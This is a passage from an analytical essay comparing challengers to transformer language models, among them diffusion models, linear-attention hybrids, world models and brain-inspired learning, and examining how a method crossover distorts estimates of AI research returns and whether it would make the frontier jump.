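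The results look very different when developers run out of new text. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite a projection that models may exhaust the supply of public human writing by 2028. To study that situation, they trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on 25 to 100 million tokens, with up to 800 passes over the same text.

After one pass over 100 million tokens, the diffusion model was much worse than the ordinary one, with a loss of 10.65 against 7.07. But the best ordinary model reached its lowest loss, 3.71, after 50 passes, and more training made it worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. Diffusion models learn by filling in random blanks, so they see each passage in many different versions, which makes it harder to memorize. Ordinary models nearly caught up when they were also trained on shuffled versions of the text, using 16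 different orders.

They then fitted a rule for the compute at which diffusion draws level, where *U* is the number of unique tokens:

compute at crossover = 191 × *U*^2.174

With 100 million tokens of training data, diffusion models would match ordinary models at about 5 × 10^19 operations. With 10 trillion tokens, which is closer to what developers of large models use, they would do so at 3.5 × 10^30. By the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, an ordinary model would use about 3 × 10^15 operations on the smaller collection and 3 × 10^25 on the larger one. The crossover therefore takes about 16,000 times the usual compute in the first case and 117,000 times in the second. If the rule held, more data would make the crossover harder to reach, even for a developer whose compute grew in proportion to the usual amount.

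However, the rule should not be relied on at 10 trillion tokens, which is 100,000 times the largest collection used in the fit, because it already looks doubtful for much smaller collections. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a diffusion model with a billion parameters overtook an ordinary one of the same size within 96 passes over a billion tokens. That takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, while the rule gives 7 × 10^21. The comparison is imperfect, because Ni and colleagues held model size fixed and judged mainly by benchmark scores, whereas the rule compares the best model of each kind for a given compute budget. But they found another crossover with 10 billion tokens of Python code, at roughly a seventieth of the compute that the rule gives.

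The more serious challenge concerns the settings used to train the incumbent. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. They gave some of the ordinary models stronger *regularization* (changes that discourage memorizing).

| Model | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|
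| Ordinary | 46.8% |
| Ordinary, with random blanks in its input | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, with stronger weight decay | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, with dropout | 51.3% |

Weight decay keeps a network's weights small, and dropout is the method AlexNet used. With either method, the ordinary model did better than diffusion. Ni and colleagues had reported that adding noise to ordinary models helped but could not close the gap, and Prabhudesai and colleagues had found no benefit. But Prabhudesai and colleagues had applied dropout only to the attention layers. Gao and colleagues also saw little gain there, and got the large gain from the layers in between.

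This is not conclusive, because the diffusion model might have kept improving after 120 passes, and Gao and colleagues did not report giving it the same extra regularization. Diffusion clearly makes better use of repeated text than an ordinary model with standard settings, but nobody has shown that it beats an ordinary model tuned for repeated text. Testing that would require tuning both kinds of model equally hard and training them until neither improves.

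### A niche in speed

On benchmarks, the best open diffusion models trained from scratch are about level with ordinary models of the same size from two years ago. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes iLLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens. The model averaged 63.9 on eight tests, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary model that Alibaba released in September 2024. After both were trained to follow instructions, iLLaDA averaged 67.1 and Qwen2.5 averaged 77.1.

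Nie and colleagues think the second gap is largely due to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA did not. If so, diffusion trails partly because it lacks a complement, the training methods that researchers spent years developing for ordinary models. Versions of these methods for diffusion now exist, so this explanation will be easy to test. It would be a mistake to count all ten points as a defect of diffusion or to assume that they will disappear.

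Developers can also avoid most of the training handicap by converting an ordinary model. Dream 7B, another diffusion model, which averaged 61.4 in the same comparison, started as Qwen2.5 and needed only 0.6 trillion tokens beyond the original 18 trillion. If diffusion succeeded this way, it would be a small final stage of training, and developers would still have to train ordinary models first.

The reason to develop diffusion language models is speed. An Nvidia H100 processor can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to load one byte from memory. Writing one token at a time for one user takes few operations per byte, so most of the chip sits idle. A diffusion model can use that spare capacity to work on several tokens at once. Wang and colleagues calculate that 8 users with blocks of 32 tokens, or 32 users with blocks of 8, are enough to keep the chip busy. An ordinary model already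 keeps the chip busy when it serves hundreds of users, so the advantage of diffusion should be greatest where few people share a chip and each wants an immediate answer.

Several companies are pursuing this niche. In June 2026, Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma, an experimental open model with 26 billion parameters. It works on 256 tokens at once and writes more than 1,000 a second on one H100, according to Tech Times' *Google's DiffusionGemma Generates Text 4x Faster* (2026). The start-up Inception released Mercury 3 in October. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model writes 1,068 tokens a second, four to eight times as fast as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the small, fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it outperforms both. Early customers use it for voice support, tutoring and agents that browse the web, where a person or program is waiting for each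 response.

By the tests described earlier, this is a sound niche, since its buyers are paying for an advantage they can already use. Whether diffusion models spread beyond it depends on how fast their general ability improves, and there is little evidence on that. Mercury 3 has over 40 times as many parameters as the first Mercury model and, by Inception's measure, three times its intelligence. This shows that diffusion models improve with scale, as ordinary models do, but not that they improve more. Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5* gives the previous version, Mercury 2.5, a score of 12 on an index of general ability, just below the median of 13 for similarly priced models, at seven times the median speed. The firm lists Mercury 2 at 11 on one page and 14 on another, so its scores don't show whether Mercury 2.5 was an improvement.

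The best ordinary models score much higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on a newer version of its index. Scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable, but a change of version would not explain most of the gap between 12 and 58. Hiner (2026) writes in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* that diffusion models could match the frontier within a year. They would have to improve much faster than ordinary models to do so, and neither the scaling laws nor the published scores suggest that they are.

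### Replacing attention with a fixed-size memory

An attention layer keeps a record of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. Doubling the length of a text therefore doubles the memory needed and roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *Linear attention* replaces the growing record with a grid of numbers whose size never changes. Each token has a *key*, which works like a label, and a *value*, which holds the content. The layer adds every pair to the same grid, and looks something up with a *query*:

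result = Σ *valueᵢ* × (*keyᵢ* · query)

If the query matches one key and is at right angles to all the others, the layer retrieves exactly the right value. But if each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another. With more keys than that, the stored items start to interfere, and a lookup returns a blend of values. *State-space models*, of which Mamba is the best known, also carry a fixed-size summary forward and let old information fade. Newer designs make better use of the same space by erasing an outdated value before writing a new one.

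The weakness shows up when a model has to find one exact detail in a long text, such as a number in a phone book. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024) measured it in models with 8 billion parameters trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but trailed on those that required copying or learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid that used attention in about 7 percent of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

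The xLSTM had a lower loss than transformers, as the previous section described, but it also has a fixed-size memory. Average loss is a poor measure of exact recall, because most tokens in ordinary text can be predicted without looking up a precise detail from thousands of words earlier. A forecaster who measured performance only by loss would conclude that pure linear designs had already overtaken transformers.

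Hybrids have spread quickly since then. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear both use three linear layers for each full-attention layer, and Nvidia's Nemotron models combine many Mamba layers with a few attention layers. Moonshot made the most useful comparison by training Kimi Linear and a full-attention model on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Kimi Linear scored higher on both short and long texts. Because only a quarter of its layers keep a growing record, it needs up to 75 percent less memory for that record, and it generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

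In 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released M1, which had seven linear layers for each attention layer, but M2, released that October, used full attention throughout. The company said that its hybrid models had matched full attention on standard benchmarks, and that clear deficits in multi-step reasoning appeared only in larger models. It also said that software for running linear layers was less mature, particularly for reusing earlier computation when many requests begin with the same text.

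MiniMax's experience is a good reason to distrust small tests of hybrids, but it doesn't show that hybrids in general are worse. MiniMax used a simpler kind of linear attention and fewer full-attention layers than Moonshot or Alibaba did. It also complained that complementary software was missing, but every company that releases a large hybrid gives programmers a reason to write it. The incumbent is improving as well. DeepSeek has reduced the computation needed for long texts with *sparse attention*, which keeps the full record but uses only the most relevant parts of it.

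The earlier test for hybrids was whether the new component's share of the work keeps rising. In these models, linear attention makes up a high share of the layers, but that share has not risen steadily towards 100 percent, and the remaining standard attention layers still handle exact recall. MiniMax went from using linear attention in seven-eighths of its layers to using none, while Alibaba and Moonshot settled on three-quarters. A lasting mixture looks more likely than the disappearance of standard attention.

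### World models and learning like a brain

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, think that text is the wrong place to start. LeCun argues that a machine should learn a *world model*, which predicts how a situation will change and how an action would affect it. His preferred design, called JEPA, hides part of an image or video and predicts an abstract summary of the missing part instead of its exact pixels. The idea is that predicting every pixel would waste the model's capacity on unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

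The best-known measurement comes from V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former colleagues at Meta released in 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan a robot arm's movements in laboratories absent from its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects with a success rate of 65 to 80 percent. That is impressive for so little robot data. But the result doesn't measure the gap to language models, because nobody has tested the two on a task that both were built to do. Without a shared measure of performance, we can't estimate when this approach would overtake language models.

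LeCun also argues that autoregressive models must fail at long tasks. If each token has a small chance *e* of leading the answer astray, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right only 37 percent of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that mistakes are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Models that check and correct their work violate the second assumption. Their success at long tasks is strong evidence against the argument, but the case for world models in robotics doesn't depend on it.

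One argument for brain-inspired learning is that brains learn language from far fewer words than language models do. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens, about 180,000 times as many. Children also see, touch and experiment, and they are born with brains shaped by evolution, so the ratio overstates how much better the brain's learning method is. Still, brains show that learning language from so few words is physically possible. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that a brain-like learning algorithm will eventually overtake language models.

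Attempts to copy the brain are at a much earlier stage. *Predictive coding*, for example, replaces backpropagation with a rule in which each layer adjusts using only signals from neighbouring layers. It has roughly matched backpropagation on small image datasets but gets worse as networks become deeper. Nobody has trained a competitive language model this way. A forecaster can measure how far such methods trail on small tasks, but the brain's abilities are not evidence that any particular algorithm is close to reproducing them.

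### The candidates ranked by evidence

| Rank | Candidate | Best evidence so far | What it would replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mixed attention and linear layers | Beat full attention in matched training, used in several large models | Most attention layers |
| 2 | Diffusion for fast writing | On sale, and level with small commercial models at several times the speed | Writing one token at a time |
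| 3 | Diffusion for scarce text | Lower loss after many passes, but not against well-regularized rivals | The training task |
| 4 | Linear or state-space layers alone | Lower loss for the same compute, but weaker recall | All attention layers |
| 5 | World models | Robot control from little robot data | Learning mainly from text |
| 6 | Brain-inspired learning | Competitive on small sets of images | Backpropagation |

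The first three candidates are changes within the transformer family. Mixed designs keep the transformer's overall structure and some of its attention, and iLLaDA is a standard transformer except in how it is trained and generates text. V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformers, so a world model could replace today's language models and still use the same kind of network. Only the fourth and sixth candidates would replace the transformer's central component or the way it learns.

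Small changes rank higher partly because they are quicker to test. A company can swap some layers in an existing design and have results in weeks, whereas a new way of learning may need years of work before a fair comparison is possible. There is therefore less evidence for or against the lower-ranked candidates, and their rank is a poor guide to how much difference they would make if they worked.

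## How progress before a crossover distorts estimates of research returns

The usual measures of AI progress track the best models available, so they miss almost all progress on methods that still perform worse than the best ones. This is a problem for economists who estimate how much progress AI research produces. They often express this as a *returns parameter*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency doubles when a developer can get the same result with half the compute.

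The returns parameter could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down if AI systems take over AI research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the simplest case, in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and better software lets those chips run more AI researchers. In this case, progress accelerates if the parameter is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Each doubling of cumulative effort requires twice as much work as the last, but it also enlarges the AI workforce. With a parameter of 1.5, the workforce becomes 2.8 times as large, so the next doubling takes about 29 percent less time. With a parameter of 0.8, the workforce grows only 1.7-fold, so each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last.

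Real research also needs experiments, which use compute that better software may not free up. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, calculate that if compute is two-thirds of research input, a fixed stock of chips cuts the effective returns to a third, which puts all their central estimates below 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that AI systems must keep taking over tasks that only humans could do before, or those tasks will hold up the rest. A value above 1 is therefore not enough for software progress to sustain its own acceleration, though all these models require it.

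### What the frontier leaves out

Suppose an incumbent technology and a challenger compete, and cumulative effort on each doubles every three years. The incumbent's efficiency doubles every two years and the challenger's doubles every year, but the challenger starts at 1/32 of the incumbent's efficiency.

| Year | Cumulative effort on each | Incumbent's efficiency | Challenger's efficiency | Frontier |
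|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 128 | 16 | 128 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 14 | 25 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 102 | 32,768 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

In the first ten years the frontier doubles five times while effort doubles three and a third times, so the returns parameter appears to be 1.5. In the next ten years it appears to be 3, even though the incumbent's returns were 1.5 and the challenger's were 3 throughout. The challenger became 1,024 times as efficient before the crossover, but none of that improvement appears in the frontier. An analyst who used all 20 years would get 2.25, which is wrong for both technologies.

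### Which way the errors point

Before the crossover, an analyst who compares the frontier with all research effort treats work on the challenger as wasted, and so understates what research achieves. This lowers the estimated returns parameter only if effort on the challenger is growing faster than effort on the incumbent, because the parameter compares growth rates. Effort on the challenger often does grow faster, since new fields start small. Suppose the incumbent has received 90 units of effort, doubling every three years, and the challenger has received 10, doubling every 18 months. After six years, total effort has grown from 100 to 520, while effort on the incumbent has quadrupled. If the incumbent has improved eightfold, the analyst will estimate returns of 1.26 using total effort, instead of 1.5 using effort on the incumbent alone.

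After the crossover, people may credit the challenger's whole rise to those who worked on it once it was famous, which overstates the returns to research. By year 13 the challenger in the table has doubled in efficiency 13 times, and comparing that with the single doubling of effort since year 10 gives returns of 13 instead of 3. Counting only the gains since year 10, but starting the tally of effort from zero in that year, understates returns. Without the earlier work, the tally grows almost sixfold between years 11 and 14, so the eightfold gain in efficiency over those years implies returns of only 1.2.

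A change of technology can also be mistaken for a change in returns. An analyst who saw the frontier's returns double in year 10 might conclude that research had become more productive, perhaps because AI had begun to help, and wrongly forecast further increases. An analyst who fitted only the first ten years would forecast too little progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort gives the returns parameter only while efficiency grows steadily. Efficiency does not grow steadily at a crossover, so the calculation does not give the returns parameter there.

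Cunningham and colleagues also describe how returns to research can seem to fall. Suppose a program has two necessary steps that each take half the running time. Making one step ten times as fast makes the program 1.8 times as fast, but a second tenfold gain in the same step adds only 9 percent. Researchers may be improving that step as easily as before, even though the program barely gets faster.

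### Charging for the failures

An analyst can correct for hidden progress by including the winning challenger's early work, but research will look too productive if the analyst leaves out the challengers that lost. In Sood and Tellis's sample, about one in three technologies that started behind overtook the leader. A funder who could not identify the winners in advance would have paid for roughly three challengers to get one success.

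As before, the effect on the returns parameter depends on growth rates. Suppose the winner's efficiency doubles every year and research effort on it doubles every three years, but effort on all challengers together doubles every two, because researchers keep starting new ones. The returns parameter is then 3 if we count only effort on the winner, but 2 if we count effort on all challengers. The lower figure is the better guide to what a larger research budget would achieve, because some of the extra money would go to challengers that fail.

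### Estimates for AI and other software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the most detailed estimates. The table compares two of them with estimates for language models. Each range covers 90 or 95 percent of the probability.

| Source | Software | Returns | Measure of effort | Change of method during the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish chess program, 2013–2024 | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | Tests of proposed changes | Yes, to neural evaluation in 2020 |
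| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | Authors of deep-learning papers on vision | Starts as neural networks take over |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | Deep-learning papers on language | Probably, from LSTMs to transformers |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | About 1 | Laboratory staff and chips | Yes for efficiency, no for effort |
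| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | Laboratory staff | Probably not, in the main data |

Forethought published two estimates in 2025. According to Tadepalli, one is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and is based on computer vision. The other, a range of 1 to 4, comes from dividing the speed of progress in several fields by the growth of their inputs. Most of these ranges include 1, so an error as large as those in the worked examples could put an estimate on the wrong side of 1.

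Chess has the best data, with about 255 measurements of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues converted Stockfish's playing strength into computing time, so that a gain of about 99 rating points counts as one doubling. In 2020 Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions, and its efficiency leapt. Dividing the growth rates gives returns of 2.4. The estimate of 0.83 comes from a model that allows for occasional leaps and for effort that grows unevenly. Even in that model, leaps as large as the one in 2020 are rare. The tests also leave out earlier neural-network research outside the Stockfish project, so the model treats as luck a gain that may have come from years of other people's work.

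For language models, the choice of effort measure can put estimated research returns above or below 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 uses published papers, but the growth rates they give for OpenAI's staff and computing budget after 2022 imply returns just under 1. Both measures leave out work done elsewhere. For example, language models use *residual connections*, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has grown more slowly than the laboratories, so including it would raise the estimate.

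Cunningham and colleagues estimate returns of 1 because they assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year. But the efficiency figure comes from the study by Ho and others, which covers 2012 to 2023 and so includes the switch to transformers, while the effort figures mostly describe the years since 2022. If effort only doubled each year over the longer period, the returns would be about 1.6. The efficiency figure is just as uncertain. Other estimates they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would give returns of 0.4 to 2.1 if effort tripled. Part of that spread arises because, as Gundlach and colleagues showed, measured progress depends on which older model is the baseline.

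Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is the newest. It relies mainly on how fast the compute needed to *run* a model has fallen for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. This measure fits the theory better than training compute does, because the compute needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. This measure alone would give returns of 1.36, but the data cover a few open models over a short period. Tadepalli therefore combines it with three estimates based on training, which lowers the result to 1.07. In simulations that vary all the inputs, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether software progress would sustain its own acceleration, more than all the other inputs together.

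Forecasters already use such figures. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, takes a default value of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues and cites vision and chess as examples. That value combines a series that contains a change of method with one that begins during such a change.

### Computer vision across 2012

The existing estimate of research returns in computer vision cannot show how much a crossover distorts such estimates. The field should otherwise be an ideal test, because neural networks overtook hand-designed features on photographs in a known year. But the estimate's efficiency data start in 2012 and consist of one average rate, a doubling every nine months. We could not tell from that average if returns had changed, for instance when vision transformers arrived in 2020.

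The measure of effort has a related problem. Erdil and colleagues counted only researchers who wrote papers about both vision and deep learning, and their figures imply that this group grew by about 89 percent a year. Many of these researchers were probably already working on vision and had switched from designed features, but they still count as new effort. If vision research as a whole had grown by 30 percent a year, a figure invented for illustration, the same progress would imply returns of 3.5 instead of about 1.4. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures of effort can grow much faster than broad ones when a field is new.

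Counting so narrowly lowers the estimate of 1.44, but choosing to study deep learning because it won raises it. The data leave out the abandoned approaches. They also leave out the work that neural-network researchers did while their methods trailed, except as part of the starting point. Nobody has measured these effects, so it is unclear whether 1.44 is too high or too low for vision research as a whole.

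Extending the data back before 2012 would help, but analysts would still have to decide how much progress the crossover represented. The winning network of 2012 was 3 to 13 years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on the measure. Adding that lead to ten years of ordinary progress would raise the estimated returns by 30 to 130 percent.

### Correcting the estimates

The most useful correction is to track challengers separately, test them on the same tasks as the incumbent, and record the compute they use. Repeated measurements of how much more compute diffusion language models need than ordinary ones are a start, since they show progress that would not appear on a chart of the best models. Analysts can then estimate each technology's research returns before anyone knows which will win.

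Research effort also needs a separate total for each approach, including those that researchers abandoned. Someone who moves from one approach to another should count as a transfer, not as growth in the field. Cunningham and colleagues already ask AI companies to publish their research spending on staff, experiments and running models. A breakdown by approach would make those figures much more informative.

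Some research cannot be assigned neatly to one technology. The economist Nicholas Bloom and others, whom Erdil and colleagues quote, gave up on estimating the returns to research on lighting. The price of light had fallen through advances in generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not assemble a record of the research effort behind all of these. In such cases an analyst can calculate the returns twice, once with all the shared work included and once with none of it.

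Finally, analysts should report results with and without the transition years, and fit the periods before and after the transition separately. They would split the chess data at 2020 and the language model data at the switch to transformers. A forecaster could then use the estimate for the technology that researchers will be improving, and consider the chance of another crossover separately.

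## Whether a new AI method would bend the trend or make it jump

If another method overtakes today's language models, it could change the frontier of AI in two ways. A *kink* changes the frontier's rate of improvement without suddenly changing its level, and a *jump* suddenly changes the level. After a kink, but not after a large jump, people can study and respond to the new method while it is only slightly better than the old one.

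### What it takes to make a jump

A challenger that everyone can use by the time of the crossover doesn't raise the frontier on the day it draws level. The frontier simply starts to grow at the challenger's rate. To cause a jump, the challenger must already be ahead when people first get to use it:

jump = (challenger's yearly growth / incumbent's yearly growth)^(years from crossover to release)

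Suppose a challenger improves tenfold a year and its developer releases it six months after the crossover. If the incumbent has not improved in that time, the release raises the frontier by a factor of 3.2 at once. If the incumbent has been improving threefold a year, the factor is only 1.8.

The table uses threefold for the incumbent, which is a realistic figure for language models. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of how fast their algorithms become more efficient, ranging from about 2.8-fold to fourfold a year.

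| Challenger's growth per year | Jump after 3 months' delay | After 6 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 10-fold | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 60-fold | 2.1 | 4.5 | 400 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.3 | 18 | 111,000 |

The 60-fold row comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability. Matching an existing level is easier than advancing the frontier, so 60-fold a year would be very fast for a new method.

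Secrecy, safety testing or a missing complement could cause a delay, but competition limits the effect on the frontier. Google went more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. Its next one, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 53 on an index of general ability, 23 points more than its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's models had jumped, but the frontier did not move, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already scored the same. A method known to several companies is therefore less likely to make the frontier jump than one that a single company keeps secret.

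### Jumps in the historical record

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures how many years ahead of the earlier trend each advance arrived. Of its 38 trends, 20 contained at least one advance that came ten or more years early. Ten events were clearly more than a century early on at least one measure. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are too high for technology in general.

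Some of the largest jumps came from technologies that people had watched improve for years. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. But aeroplanes could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to cross nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of public progress in aeroplanes appeared as a single jump in the speed record for Atlantic crossings.

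Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one was bound to be much faster than aeroplanes. Grace notes that someone following the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. A forecaster should therefore ask whether a challenger must pass some threshold, such as range or reliability, before its other strengths matter.

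Superconductors show how quickly a new approach can surpass the old one after matching it. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found an unusual ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and a year later a related one did so above 90. By AI Impacts' measure, the second discovery was 140 years ahead of the trend. The record temperature had been rising by 0.4 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

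Sharp changes in a trend's rate of progress often coincide with jumps. Grace counted 15 trends with such changes, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess programs and the ImageNet contest, had an advance that came ten years early. But in a field where efficiency triples every year, ten years of progress multiplies efficiency by about 59,000. A method that made AI a hundred times as efficient would be only about four years early and would not count. The survey is therefore good evidence that enormous jumps are uncommon, but little evidence about jumps of tenfold or a hundredfold.

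### Three forecasts of gradual change

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that slightly weaker systems will have large effects before the most powerful ones arrive. He expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A valuable technology attracts many developers, and some will sell a weaker version as soon as it is worth buying. They can also make a weaker system useful before it matches people in every respect, by running it faster, enlarging it or making many copies. Language models have developed this way so far, with years of weaker products attracting the money for better ones.

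In a 2021 discussion of the essay with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more abrupt change, objects that a precursor can contain most of a technology without having much of its effect. Chimpanzees have brains very like ours, but they have not built spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. The history of flight partly supports both sides. Weaker aeroplanes came first, and people could see them, but no aeroplane crossed the Atlantic at half the eventual speed. Christiano's argument is most convincing for work that a weaker system can do in part, such as writing code that a person then corrects.

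The essayist Scott Alexander doubts that a new method would even bend the trend. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, he argues that AI companies will not risk a new method while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects the companies to spend a few months trying proposals they already have, after which progress will resume from the same level at the same rate. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which a new method would not have to repeat because the companies will already have the computing power.

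This is plausible if growth in money and chips sets the pace of progress whatever the method. But when language models stall, the best alternative may not be at the same level. If it is a tenth as efficient and improves threefold a year, the frontier will stay flat for about two years. If it is already ahead, the frontier will jump. On ImageNet, methods that used hand-designed features had nearly stopped improving by 2012, and the neural network that replaced them was much more accurate from the start.

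Companies also adopt smaller changes without waiting for a stall, as Alibaba and Moonshot did with linear attention. Alexander's claim is more convincing for methods that would require a company to start over.

A third forecast comes from a commenter on *A Bear Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author expects no known approach to produce human-level general AI. Assuming a major new design would be needed, the commenter thought it would most likely appear in 2027, overtake transformers in 2029 and then raise the rate of progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2. If progress is measured on a logarithmic scale, threefold yearly growth would become fivefold to ninefold. Even at ninefold growth, a six-month delay would cause only a 1.7-fold jump.

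The commenter relied on the switch from LSTMs to transformers in language models, which less than doubled the rate of improvement. Later measurements by Gundlach and colleagues support this, with the transformer's scaling exponent about 1.4 times the LSTM's. One switch is a small sample, but this forecast has the closest precedent of the three.

### Byrnes's case for a jump

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that the next AI method will take between zero and two years to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at working things out in essentially every field. He thinks this will require only about 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models.

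Byrnes argues that a far more capable learning algorithm is possible because the human brain already runs one. Its design must be fairly simple, since it fits in the genome, and the same design has let people learn farming, physics and business without modification. He believes that language models lack this core ability and that more computing power will not supply it.

Byrnes expects a brain-like system to give so little warning because it would have to develop its abilities from scratch. Language models became useful early because they learned to imitate human writing, but a system that learned more as people do could not gain ability this way. He compares it to AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. He expects most of the research to come before the system could do anything that language models could not, and going from human to superhuman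 ability to take little more research.

Finally, Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train such a system to human level. Its developers would not need revenue to pay for computing power, so they would have little reason to sell weaker versions. Both the challenger's growth and the delay before release would then be large in the formula for a jump.

### Testing the premises

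Imitation is a good explanation of why language models were useful early. They could write passable text and code long before they could reliably solve hard problems. But a method without imitation could also be useful before it is almost superhuman. V-JEPA 2, which learned mainly by predicting video, can already pick up unfamiliar objects with a robot arm, and Byrnes himself allows that an early version of the new method might make money in robotics.

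Developers could also build the new method onto an existing language model, as some have done with diffusion. Such a hybrid would start with the language model's abilities and could be useful almost immediately. Byrnes's forecast therefore depends on the new method being hard to combine with the old one, which nobody can test yet.

Byrnes also argues that imitation is naturally limited to existing human knowledge, but recent results count heavily against this. He cited the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers with a $1 million prize, to show that an idea can stay undiscovered for a long time despite a large reward. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the conjecture with the company's language model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The community behind the proof-checking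 language Lean certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

His narrower point still holds, because the problem did stay open for 167 years. But the proof was not part of existing human knowledge, so language models can go beyond what they imitate, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The proof also makes his view that they will remain research tools, in the same category as a search engine, less plausible. They might help find the next method, so a company with a lot of computing power might be the first to have it.

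The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years has the least evidence behind it. Byrnes asks sceptics to name a bottleneck that would let a system do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence for hundreds of person-years. Candidates from the earlier cases include missing training data, immature software and settings that suit only the incumbent. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replies that the long series of improvements to language models comes from their dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like system would not share. In one case that supports him, rectification alone doubled a neural network's accuracy on Caltech-101, but researchers needed three more years and a much larger set of photographs to win ImageNet.

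Even if Byrnes is right about the challenger, the size of the jump also depends on how capable the incumbent is. A system that rises from nothing to superintelligence in two years would transform the world if language models had stalled in 2025, but it would cause a much smaller jump if they were close to superintelligence by then.

### Reasoning models as a test case

The clearest recent change in method came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first *reasoning model*. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems in many steps before answering. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated how much more training compute GPT-4o, an ordinary model, would have needed to match o1. They fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then found the compute at which the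 curve reached o1's score.

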